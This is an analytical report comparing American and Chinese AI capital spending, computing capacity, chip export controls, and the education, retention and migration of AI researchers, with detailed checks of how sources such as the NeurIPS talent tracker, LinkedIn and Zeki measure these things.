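Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined capex of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives about $420 billion for major American technology companies. Either figure is more than all private investment in AI companies worldwide that year.

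Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to the October 2026 Fortune report *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The total of up to $740 billion would be about 80% more than in 2025.

Chinese companies spend far less.

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, spent about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2025 and had a preliminary plan for 160 billion in 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025.
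- Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years. It told investors that it had spent about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) in the four quarters to September 2025.
- Tencent spent 76.8 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024 and expected to spend somewhat more in 2025.
- Baidu's spending is much smaller, on the order of 10 billion yuan a year.

Together these come to roughly $50 billion for 2025, an eighth of the American figure. China's three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, planned to spend about 290 billion yuan ($40 billion) more that year, but most of it was for phone and data networks. China Mobile, the largest, set aside 37.3 billion of its 151.2 billion yuan for computing. Counting all three companies' spending in full would lower the ratio of American to Chinese spending to between four and five to one, but would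 overstate China's spending on computing.

The gap is likely to be wider in 2026. ByteDance planned an increase of about 7%, though that was an early figure, and Alibaba has said it will exceed its pledge.

Capital spending is a rough measure of spending on AI. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. The figures also count spending under the country where a company has its headquarters, so the US total includes data centres abroad, such as those covered by the $17.5 billion that Microsoft has promised to invest in India. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 spending above $150 billion, but Alphabet itself reported about $91 billion. The larger number may be one quarter's spending multiplied by four.

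### Why capex and private investment do not add up

Adding capex to private investment counts some money twice. For example, investors might put $1 billion into an AI start-up, which Quid records as private investment. If the start-up spends much of it renting computers from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses that income to buy more chips, the same money also appears in the cloud company's capex.

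According to Epoch AI estimates published by Stanford HAI, OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, mostly to rent cloud capacity. Their combined $23 billion is less than 6% of the four big companies' capital spending, so the double counting that year was small. It will grow because OpenAI has signed a five-year, $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle that begins in 2027, and Oracle has to build data centres before it can collect the rent.

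Cloud providers' investments in start-ups add to the overlap. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. In China, Alibaba and Tencent have backed start-ups that are potential cloud customers.

Cloud companies pay for much of their capex with profits from their other businesses. Figures for private investment in start-ups leave this money out, so the two measures are best read together. The United States led China by 23 to 1 in private investment and about 8 to 1 in capex in 2025.

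### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is a useful check on these sums because it measures what the money bought. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), an Epoch AI study, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify in March 2025, and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners may be less willing to publish details of their machines. The American lead of five to one is smaller than the lead in capital spending, as one would expect, since companies built this capacity before the largest American spending began.

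Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, counts 85 large AI computing clusters in China that are publicly owned or public-private, compared with 41 in North America. But the clusters vary widely in size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

### Chip export controls

A dollar of capital spending in China often buys less computing than a dollar spent in the United States, because the US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls began in October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened them a year later. Since then, sellers have needed a licence for any data-centre chip above a set score, which is roughly the number of calculations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. The main threshold is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, scores about 15,800.

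Nvidia designed the H20, which has a score of about 2,400, for the Chinese market. It is about a seventh as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, but its fast memory makes it better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well. It reversed course in July, and Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing rules in January 2026.

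Export controls affect the capex figures. In November 2025 Tencent said that it would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Low Chinese spending is therefore partly due to a shortage of chips rather than a lack of money or interest. Chinese companies can buy chips from Huawei and other domestic makers, but American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit the number and speed of the chips China can produce.

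Chinese companies can also rent computing in other countries, for example in Malaysian data centres. The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have made this harder by extending chip licensing to much of the world, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Rent is an operating cost, so it is not part of the Chinese company's capital spending, and counts of computing by location include the rented capacity in the host country's total.

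## Where leading AI researchers were educated and where they work

By the best-known measure, more leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. Of those the Carnegie Endowment traced for 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. The United States still attracts many more of these researchers from abroad than it loses, while the reverse is true of China.

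### How the tracker works

MacroPolo began the count in 2020 as the Global AI Talent Tracker and closed in 2025. Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's East Asia centre, published a third edition in September 2026.

Each edition starts from the researchers who wrote one year's NeurIPS papers. For each researcher, the compilers record the countries of the first degree, the graduate degree and the current workplace, as MacroPolo's 2019 count did. They treat Hong Kong as part of China.

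MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains how its staff compiled the data for the 2022 conference. They drew 186 papers at random and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. For graduate school, they used the highest degree a person had earned or was working towards. If an author listed several employers, they used the email address on the paper to choose one. Doctoral students count towards the country where they study, so "working in China" includes doctoral study there.

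The country where researchers earned their first degree is an imperfect proxy for where they come from. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Boston counts as American, so the Chinese share is somewhat too low.

MacroPolo chose NeurIPS because it accepts only about a quarter of submitted papers and concentrates on neural networks, the technology behind most recent advances in AI. MacroPolo calls the people whose papers are accepted the top 20% or so of AI researchers. It assumes only that this group is the most likely to make breakthroughs, and takes no side on whether a country gains more from a small elite or a large workforce of ordinary engineers.

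### Three editions

The 2019 shares below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which reuses the first edition's data.

| Conference | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |
| Of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
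| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% |
| Retention rate, China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The share of NeurIPS authors who were Chinese-educated rose from 14% in 2009 to a quarter in 2018, or from around 100 people to nearly 1,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*.

The number of authors working in the United States rose even as their share fell, because the conference more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. The papers MacroPolo sampled for 2022 had an average of 4.7 authors, which implies roughly 12,500 authors at most, and fewer if some people wrote several papers. The 2025 conference had 25,677. On these rough numbers, authors working in the United States increased from under 6,000 to about 8,800, while those working in China tripled from about 3,400 to about 10,400.

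The 2025 edition also used a different source: OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS handles submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. The exact sample size was 10,280, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post.

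### How far off the figures could be

A share measured in a random sample usually differs somewhat from the true share by chance. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people in the sample. In 2019, 29% of the 675 authors were of Chinese origin, which gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71/675), or 3.4 percentage points either way. In 2025, 41% of the 10,280 authors worked in China, which gives a margin of a little under 1 point.

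The formula assumes that the compilers picked each person independently. MacroPolo instead picked papers and included everyone on them. Co-authors often work in the same country, so 675 authors provide less information than 675 independent picks would. MacroPolo gives a margin of 7 points for both editions, which is about what the formula yields if n is the number of papers (175 in 2019). The true margin on the 29% is between 3.4 and 7 points. Even at 7 points, the changes since 2019 are too large to be due to chance.

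Chinese subgroups in the earliest work were very small. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner based on the 2018 conference, estimated that 78% of Chinese researchers who attended graduate school in the United States stayed there afterward. The estimate was based on 14 people, 11 of whom stayed, and had a margin of error of 22 percentage points.

The 2025 sample is large enough to remove most of the chance error, but it may have a bias that a larger sample would not fix. Ma and Yang traced 40% of the authors. If those are the people who filled in their OpenReview profiles completely, and authors in China do so more diligently than authors elsewhere, the sample will contain too many authors in China. The bias would have to be fairly large to reverse the result. China leads by 6.4 points among the traced authors, so the United States would need to lead by more than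 4 points among the untraced 60% for the two countries to be level.

A separate count suggests that any bias is modest. In *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* (March 2026), The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found 37% of the authors in Chinese organisations and 32% in American ones. China leads in both counts, and its retention rates are almost the same, at 68% and 69%.

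The other shares differ more than chance should allow. The Economist found that half of the authors started their careers in China, while the Carnegie Endowment found 57%. All four of The Economist's main shares (origin and workplace for both countries) are about a tenth lower than the Carnegie Endowment's. That would happen if The Economist included authors with incomplete histories in its total and the Carnegie Endowment left them out. In that case the two studies agree, and the choice is whether to quote shares of all authors or only of those with known careers.

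### Why accounts of 2022 disagree

The Carnegie Endowment reports that 46% of the leading AI researchers at the NeurIPS 2022 conference worked in the United States and 27% in China. Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, give 42% and 28% for the same conference. Both sets of figures come from the second edition of MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker.

Nobody has published an explanation, but the most likely one is that MacroPolo recorded two countries for each workplace, the one where the person works and the one where the employer has its headquarters. A researcher at Google's London laboratory would count under Britain by location and under the United States by headquarters. American companies have more research laboratories abroad than foreign companies have in America, so counting by headquarters should raise the American share. It should also lower China's slightly, because Microsoft's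 staff in Beijing would count under the United States. The figures fit this, with 46% rather than 42% for the United States and 27% rather than 28% for China.

Excluding authors whose workplace is unknown could not explain the difference, because that would raise both countries' shares. Excluding graduate students might explain it, if China's authors include more of them. MacroPolo recorded which authors were still students.

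The American share fell by 12 points in three years if measured from 46%, but by 8 points if measured from 42%. China's share rose by 13 or 14 points either way.

### How China can lead in workers and still lose people

The 2025 edition reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Readers can reconstruct the full account of gains and losses among the 10,280 people in the sample from the edition's figures for the share working in each country and its retention rates (89% for the United States, 69% for China). The calculation is more precise with the workplace shares to one decimal place, which The Information reports as 40.6% for the United States and 34.2% for China.

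| Researchers in the sample (approximate) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree there | 1,370 | 5,900 |
| Of these, work there now | 1,220 | 4,070 |
| Of these, work in another country | 150 | 1,830 |
| Came from another country | 2,300 | 100 |
| Total working there | 3,520 | 4,170 |
| Net gain or loss | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The net figure is the number of people who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. China has the larger workforce because it educated more than four times as many of these researchers as the United States did. Three in ten of them now work elsewhere, but the roughly 4,070 who remain still outnumber all the researchers working in the United States. Only about 100 of the 4,170 researchers in China took their first degree elsewhere, compared with nearly two thirds of those in the United States.

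The net figures compare where people took a first degree with where they work now, so "a net gain in 2025" does not mean migration during that year. Someone who left China in 1999 and never went back is counted in its net loss of 1,729. The figures also cover only the sample. If the untraced authors are similar, the figures for the whole conference would be about two and a half times as large.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports that in 2025, 30 Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report, contrasts the imbalance with two years of Chinese efforts to attract foreigners with a visa for scientists and large research grants. The exchange is very one-sided, but the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence that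 it has become less so, because the 2022 ratio depends on very few people. According to KrASIA, Chinese-educated researchers made up 38% of those at American organisations in 2022, which is about 140 or 150 people in a sample of 867. A ratio of 46 to 1 therefore implies about three Americans in China, and one more would have lowered it to between 35 and 40. The 2025 ratio is based on more Americans in China, about 50, but still has a wide margin of error.

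It is also unclear whether America's dependence on Chinese-educated researchers is still growing. Their share of the researchers working in the United States rose from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022. Carnegie Endowment found that it rose another 4 points by 2025, which would make it about 42%. The Economist's figure is lower than the 2022 share, at roughly 35%, the same as the share with an American first degree.

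### More graduates, and more of them staying

China's share of the workforce grew by 13.5 percentage points in three years. About 7 points came from an increase in the share of the conference's authors with Chinese first degrees, and about 6 from an increase in the share of those graduates working in China. If retention had not risen, China would have had about 34% of the researchers in 2025, and the United States, where most graduates who leave China end up, would probably still have been several points ahead.

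The decision to stay in China often comes at the start of graduate school. MacroPolo estimated that nearly 60% of the Chinese-born authors at the 2018 conference had gone to graduate school in the United States and 35% in China. The Economist found that by 2025, three fifths continued their studies in China. People who take a doctorate abroad tend to begin their careers there, so students who stay home for graduate school are much less likely to leave afterwards.

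Ma and Yang suggest two causes, more jobs in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules for Chinese graduate students. The Economist adds that Chinese universities have improved, and that programmes to bring researchers home offer salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. None of these studies separates the causes, and figures in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) suggest that part of the change has little to do with China or the United States. The share of leading researchers working outside their country of origin fell by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, to 42%. Over the same period, the share of Indian-educated researchers working in India rose from almost none to a fifth. The pandemic also made travel difficult during those years.

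Some Chinese researchers who go abroad are now more likely to return. Of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had returned to China by 2019 and 28% by 2025, according to The Economist. It is hard to tell how many of the newest graduates will return, since many are still postdoctoral researchers or in a first job. *China AI Atlas*, which groups researchers by the year in which they probably finished a doctorate, finds that a meaningful share of the older groups who studied abroad have returned. Its 2025 group has 1,480 people and its 2015 group has 164, so any snapshot of the whole population consists largely of people who have not yet had time to decide.

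The same problem affects the retention rate. It counts a doctoral student in Beijing as retained and a Chinese doctoral student in California as lost, though either may later move to the other place. According to Digital Science, a data company whose figures The Economist uses, 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, against about 30% in the West, so the Chinese rate is the less settled of the two.

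The Economist calculates that researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Part of that trend cannot continue indefinitely. If the share of authors with Chinese degrees stayed at 57%, China would have to keep about 87% of them, nearly the American retention rate, to reach two to one. China's rate would have to rise 18 points in three years, after rising 12 points in the last three.

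### The most selective group

Each edition before 2025 also examined the much smaller group of researchers whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation. MacroPolo treats this group as the top 2% of the field. For 2022 it traced all 955 authors who contributed to the 190 oral papers, so those figures have no sampling error.

The United States was much further ahead in this group. In 2023, when China already had more than a quarter of the wider sample, MacroPolo called the United States "far and away the leading destination" for the most elite researchers. zhangxinyue (2025), writing on the Chinese business site TMTPost, gives 2022 figures that fit the elite group: 12% of the researchers worked in China, while 28% had earned their first degrees in the United States and 26% in China.

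The difference was even greater in 2018. Of the 113 researchers with oral papers at that year's conference, 10 were Chinese-born, about 9%, compared with a quarter of all the conference's authors. All ten worked at American institutions or were about to join one, while 33% of all Chinese-born authors at the conference worked at Chinese institutions.

Comparisons of this elite group over time are unreliable because its size depends on how many oral papers NeurIPS chooses. It chose about 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and about 1.8% in 2022, which may explain some of China's progress in the "top 2%" between those years. Carnegie Endowment's main findings for 2025 cover the whole sample, so they don't show whether the American lead at the very top has narrowed or disappeared since 2022.

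Counting a broader group of researchers favours China. Digital Science counts about 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one, compared with 1.2 to one among NeurIPS authors. The totals depend heavily on the definition. Zeki uses a much looser one and counts about 16 times as many AI authors and inventors in the United States as Digital Science counts active researchers there.

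### Following the same people over time

The tracker covers different people at each conference, so it cannot show what became of the researchers it counted earlier. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, all the Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 worked in other countries.

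Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and 6 are finishing doctorates or are postdoctoral researchers. More than half of those at companies work for seven large technology firms, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The 10 who went to China include two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned in 2023.

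With a sample of 100 people, the 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points. It is close to the long-term pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who come to the United States for a doctorate stay. Sheehan and Zhuang found this surprising because the years in between included visa restrictions, failed prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists and the pandemic.

A study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek seems to point the opposite way. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, an update by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart that the Hoover Institution published with Stanford HAI in June 2026, covers the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Johnston and Zegart found past or present employers and universities for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Of those who had moved internationally, 70.3% ended up in China.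 Eighty had been at an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the United States had also gone back.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Sheehan and Zhuang looked at how many people who were in the United States in 2019 had since left, while Johnston and Zegart looked at how many people who had worked on a Chinese company's models had been abroad. Each study's choice of sample largely determined what it could find.

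Suppose 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers were at American institutions in 2019 and, in the same proportions as the sample, 870 stayed, 100 went to China and 30 went elsewhere. A later study of the staff of a company in China would include some of the 100 and almost none of the 870. Almost everyone in that study who had once worked in America would have returned to China, even though only one in ten of the 1,000 did.

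For the same reason, the DeepSeek data can't show whether a longer stay in the United States makes researchers more likely to remain there. Johnston and Zegart report that length of stay did not predict who returned, but researchers who settled there permanently were unlikely to become DeepSeek authors.

The 2019 sample misses people who returned to China before 2019, people who arrived in the United States later, and people who never went. The tracker finds the change among those who never went. Together, the studies fit an account in which Chinese researchers already established in the United States have mostly stayed, while a growing share of younger ones train and work in China. The DeepSeek study adds evidence that a company can build competitive models largely with people from this younger group.

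The evidence for that last point has weaknesses, though most of them make China's domestic training look less important than it is. In a first study of 223 DeepSeek authors, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) matched names with profiles in the OpenAlex catalogue. The American institutions in the matched careers include a children's hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a charity for infants. These are odd employers for people who build language models, so the catalogue has probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other scientists of the same name. Such errors would mostly add foreign experience that the DeepSeek authors never had, so the true share who have never left China is probably above 53.5%.

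Many of the real foreign careers were also brief. In the first study, 49 of 201 authors had an American affiliation, and 31 of those 49 had it for only one year, possibly for a visit or an exchange. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, had a degree from outside China.

The domestic share is also uncertain because Johnston and Zegart have no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. It would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China and 41% if none had. Authors without records in the first study had published very little, which suggests they were junior staff, who are more likely never to have left China. DeepSeek's author lists also include staff who label data or handle legal compliance, so not all 356 are researchers in the sense that NeurIPS authors are.

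### Researchers who do not publish

All the figures based on NeurIPS leave out researchers who do not publish, including many of the people who build the most capable American models. The Economist acknowledges this limitation in its own figures and adds that Chinese authors may be over-represented. This is because Chinese academics often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep the research behind them secret.

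Ma and Yang argue that using the same conference, NeurIPS, each time allows a fair comparison between years, and that theirs is the only continuous record of elite AI talent over the past six years. But the comparison is fair only if publishing habits have stayed the same. If American companies have become more secretive about their research since 2019, part of the American decline comes from their publishing less rather than from researchers leaving. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, and Peking University now leads, followed by Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. That change could reflect the growth of universities in Asia, Google publishing less, or both.

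China's lead of 6.4 points among 25,677 NeurIPS authors comes to about 1,640 people. The two countries would be level if American companies had that many more researchers of the same calibre who do not publish at the conference than Chinese companies have. The Economist found 483 names on the list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, though the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, and some of the researchers on it surely publish elsewhere. A few companies of that size could make up the difference. China clearly leads among conference authors but may not lead among all top researchers.

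The findings on education hold up much better. If 1,640 people were added to the American total and none of them had a Chinese degree, the Chinese-origin share of the whole group would still be 54%. Some of them would have one. In the GPT-5 list, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, and according to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory were from China. Adding those of Chinese origin would slightly lower China's retention rate, since they work in America. If they made up 40% of the missing 1,640, the rate would be 66% instead of 69%, still well above the 57% of 2022.

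The objection largely does not apply to Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, because they looked up each of the 100 people by name. A researcher who moved to a secretive company and stopped publishing still counts as having stayed.

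## AI hiring and net migration of AI skills

Most comparisons of AI hiring and migration use data from the networking site LinkedIn. Lists of conference authors show where researchers ended up, but not how many people AI employers hired in a given year or how many crossed a border. By LinkedIn's measures, hiring of people with AI skills in the United States grew about 9% faster than overall hiring in 2025, and more people with such skills moved to the country than left it. LinkedIn publishes no such figures for mainland China.

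### LinkedIn's three measures

The measures use the same definition of "AI talent". According to Stanford HAI, LinkedIn counts members who have listed at least two AI engineering skills, or who hold or have held an AI job such as data scientist or machine learning engineer. AI engineering skills are those used to build AI systems, such as machine learning and computer vision. Writing prompts and using ChatGPT don't count, because LinkedIn classes them as "AI literacy".

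The group is still far larger than the one that publishes at NeurIPS. In LinkedIn's example, it makes up 0.88% of American members. That share of 200 million members, somewhat fewer than the United States has, would be 1.76 million people.

The first measure is the size of this group relative to LinkedIn's membership:

AI talent concentration = members who count as AI talent ÷ all members in the country

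Israel had the highest concentration of AI talent in 2025, at 2.1%. The United States was not among the top fifteen countries, the last of which had 0.95%. The measure depends on who joins LinkedIn. A country where only office workers with degrees use the site will appear to have a higher concentration of AI talent than one where almost everyone uses it. The measure also rises when people add fashionable skills to their profiles without changing what they do.

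The second measure compares the growth of AI hiring with the growth of all hiring. LinkedIn starts with a hiring rate, the share of members who started a job with a new employer and added it to their profile in the same period. It calculates the rate for all members and again for AI talent only. Then:

Relative AI hiring rate = (AI hiring rate this year ÷ AI hiring rate last year) ÷ (overall hiring rate this year ÷ overall hiring rate last year) − 1

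The relative AI hiring rate can be positive even when AI hiring falls, if overall hiring falls by a larger proportion. For example, if the overall hiring rate falls from 2% to 1.8% and the AI hiring rate from 3% to 2.94%, the overall rate is 0.9 times its old level and the AI rate is 0.98 times. The relative AI hiring rate is then 0.98 ÷ 0.9 − 1, or about +9%.

The third measure is movement between countries:

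Net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ members at the end of the year × 10,000

A move counts when a member changes the location on their profile, for instance from Paris to London. A figure of 1.2 means 1.2 more arrivals than departures per 10,000 members, or 24,000 in a country with 200 million members. A small country can rank high on this measure with few net arrivals. Luxembourg led in 2025 with 5.23, which would be about 260 people if it had half a million members.

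According to *LinkedIn data*, migration before and after 2019 should be compared with caution, because that year LinkedIn began to include people with AI job titles as well as those with AI skills. Since 2023, only engineering skills have counted towards migration.

### American hiring in 2025

The United States had a relative AI hiring rate of 8.97% in 2025, ranking 22nd of the 46 countries in Stanford HAI's chart. Indonesia ranked first at 31.7%, and Sweden was near the bottom at −11.6%. The ranking measures growth rather than size, so a country with a small AI workforce can easily lead it.

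The appendix to the same report illustrates the measure with an American figure of 24.7% but does not give a year. The figure is probably for 2024, left over from an earlier edition. If so, AI hiring outpaced overall hiring by much less in 2025 than in 2024, and the AI hiring rate rose about 36% relative to the overall rate from 2023 to 2025 (1.247 × 1.0897 = 1.359).

Lightcast, which collects job adverts from more than 51,000 websites, found that 2.56% of American adverts in 2025 listed AI skills. California had 170,881 of these adverts, 17.18% of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. In the information sector, which includes software and media companies, the share rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 13.2% in 2025. Lightcast counts an advert if it names any of more than 300 skills, including ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Many of these jobs therefore involve using AI rather than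 building it, so the category is wider than LinkedIn's.

Weak hiring outside AI may account for part of the American relative AI hiring rate. In September 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was close to 20% below its 2022 peak, according to payroll data reproduced by Stanford HAI. When companies hire fewer junior programmers, the overall hiring rate falls and the relative AI hiring rate rises, even if AI hiring does not change.

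### Two figures for American migration

On adjacent pages, Stanford HAI gives two different values for US net AI talent migration in 2025. The value is 1.22 in a bar chart of the leading countries, rounded to 1.2 in the text, and 0.92 in a set of line charts. The charts have the same title, source and unit, and Stanford HAI does not explain the difference.

| Net AI talent migration, 2025 (per 10,000 members) | Bar chart | Line charts |
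|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Germany | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| Hong Kong | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Australia | 1.79 | 1.77 |

A different denominator does not explain the differences between the line charts and the bar chart, because it would shift all countries in a similar way. In the line charts, the American figure is lower, the German one is six times as high and the Australian one is almost the same. A simple misprint does not explain them either, because it would affect one country and the figures differ for most. Ireland, with 2.48 in the line charts, should also be among the top fifteen in the bar chart, but it is missing.

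The most likely cause is that the two charts use different extracts of LinkedIn's data, perhaps covering different months or using different versions of the definition of AI talent. In a country with 200 million members, the gap between 1.22 and 0.92 per 10,000 members is 6,000 people. The appendix gives a third American figure, 1.07, also without a year. If that is the value for 2024, net migration to the United States rose in 2025 according to one chart and fell according to the other. It is safest to conclude that the United States had a net gain of roughly one person per 10,000 members, with no clear trend.

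### Why mainland China is missing

LinkedIn opened a Chinese-language site in 2014 and announced in October 2021 that it would close the site, citing a harder operating environment and stricter compliance requirements. It replaced the site with InCareer, a jobs app without a social feed, which it shut down in August 2023.

LinkedIn's withdrawal from China ended any prospect of Chinese figures, but its membership there was already far below its usual threshold of 40% of the labour force. When it announced the closure, it had a little over 50 million members in China, about 7% of the workforce.

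China's absence also distorts the American migration figure. LinkedIn records a move only when an existing member changes location. An engineer from Shanghai who first joins LinkedIn after starting work in Seattle is never counted as an arrival, and one who returns to Shanghai and stops using the site is still counted in Seattle. LinkedIn therefore misses moves in both directions between the two countries, and it is unclear from its figures which error is larger.

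LinkedIn does cover Hong Kong, but the city has about 7.5 million people and an economy built on finance and trade, so its labour market is a poor guide to Beijing's or Shenzhen's. Hong Kong's relative AI hiring rate was 9.9% in 2025, close to the American rate, and 3.5% of its job adverts listed AI skills, a larger share than in the United States.

### The claim of an 89% fall

The best-known statistic about AI migration comes from Zeki, not LinkedIn. Stanford HAI reports that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers moved to the United States in 2025 than in 2017, and that the number fell 80% in the latest year.

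The claim relies on Zeki's series, which measures net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals alone. Net flow can fall sharply even if arrivals stay the same. If 1,000 people arrive and 764 leave in one year, the net flow is 236. If 1,000 arrive and 974 leave in a later year, it is 26, which is 89% lower.

The American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 89% lower than in 2017 and 80% lower than in 2024, which implies net flows of about 236 and 130 in those years.

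Stanford HAI labels the series a 12-month rolling average, and every country's 2025 value is a multiple of one-twelfth. India's −16.92, for example, is −203 ÷ 12. An average of twelve monthly head counts would produce this pattern, so multiplying a value by twelve should give people per year.

| Year | Net flow to the United States, monthly average | People per year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (implied) | 236 | 2,800 |
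| 2022 | 324.6 | 3,900 |
| 2024 (implied) | 130 | 1,600 |
| 2025 | 26.0 | 312 |

The United States still had a net gain of 312 people in 2025, but that is tiny next to the 220,520 authors and inventors Zeki counts there. It is also far below the tens of thousands that LinkedIn's measure implies, because Zeki defines AI talent much more narrowly.

The net flow rose by more than a third between 2017 and 2022 and then fell by 92% in three years, so measuring from 2017 makes the decline look longer than it was. Stanford HAI says the decline is accelerating, which is true in percentages because similar yearly losses are a larger share of a smaller total. In head counts, the monthly average fell by about 97 a year from 2022 to 2024 and by 104 in 2025, so the pace hardly changed.

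Stanford HAI does not state whether it counts people who move to the United States from China, which is not among Zeki's 21 countries, as arrivals, but the published figures can be used to check. A move between two of the 21 countries adds one person to one country and subtracts one from the other, so the total across all 21 stays the same. A move from China, if counted, would add one person to the United States and raise the total by one.

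In 2025 the countries with a net gain, led by the United States, Britain and Saudi Arabia, gained 502 people between them, and those with a net loss, led by India and Canada, lost 498. Because many AI researchers in the United States come from China, Iran and other countries outside the 21, it is far more likely that Zeki leaves out nearly all moves to and from the rest of the world than that those moves happened to balance. If so, the 89% claim does not cover movement between the United States and China.

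It mostly covers movement from India. India lost about 17 people a month in 2025, but the scale of its chart runs down to −350, so its largest loss was probably in the hundreds. The American gain and the Indian loss seem to have shrunk together.

Zeki's career data comes largely from public profiles, which people often update months after a move. Until they do, Zeki keeps them listed at their last known residence, so recent moves are missing from the data. This pushes the latest net flow towards zero in every country, and the rolling average does not correct for it.

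Delays in recording moves are unlikely to explain the whole fall. If a third of the moves in 2025 were still unrecorded, and arrivals and departures were equally affected, the true net gain would be about 470 people, 83% below 2017. For the true fall to be only 50%, more than three quarters of the 2025 moves would have to be unrecorded.

Zeki's data also undercounts recent arrivals more than recent departures. People enter the data by producing something, such as a paper, so a student who moved to California in 2025 may not appear for years, and the 2025 move will not be counted until then. People who leave the United States tend to be further along in their careers and are more likely to be in the data already. The net flow for the newest years will therefore probably rise in later editions, by an unknown amount.

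LinkedIn's figures show no comparable fall. American net migration in 2025 was within about 15% of the undated 1.07, whichever chart one uses. The two sources cover different people, and a steep fall among researchers might not show up in LinkedIn's much larger group. The evidence supports a sharp drop since 2022 in the net gain of published AI specialists from the 20 other countries that Zeki covers, but not the claim that 89% fewer researchers move to the United States.

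The think tank interface, using data from September 2025, found that the Chinese-trained share of the AI workforce was falling across major destination countries while the Indian-trained share was growing. These shares cover everyone in the AI workforce, not just one year's arrivals, so the finding can hold even if Indian migration slowed sharply in 2025. The number of Chinese-trained workers may still have grown, but more slowly than the rest of the workforce.

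### AI hiring in China

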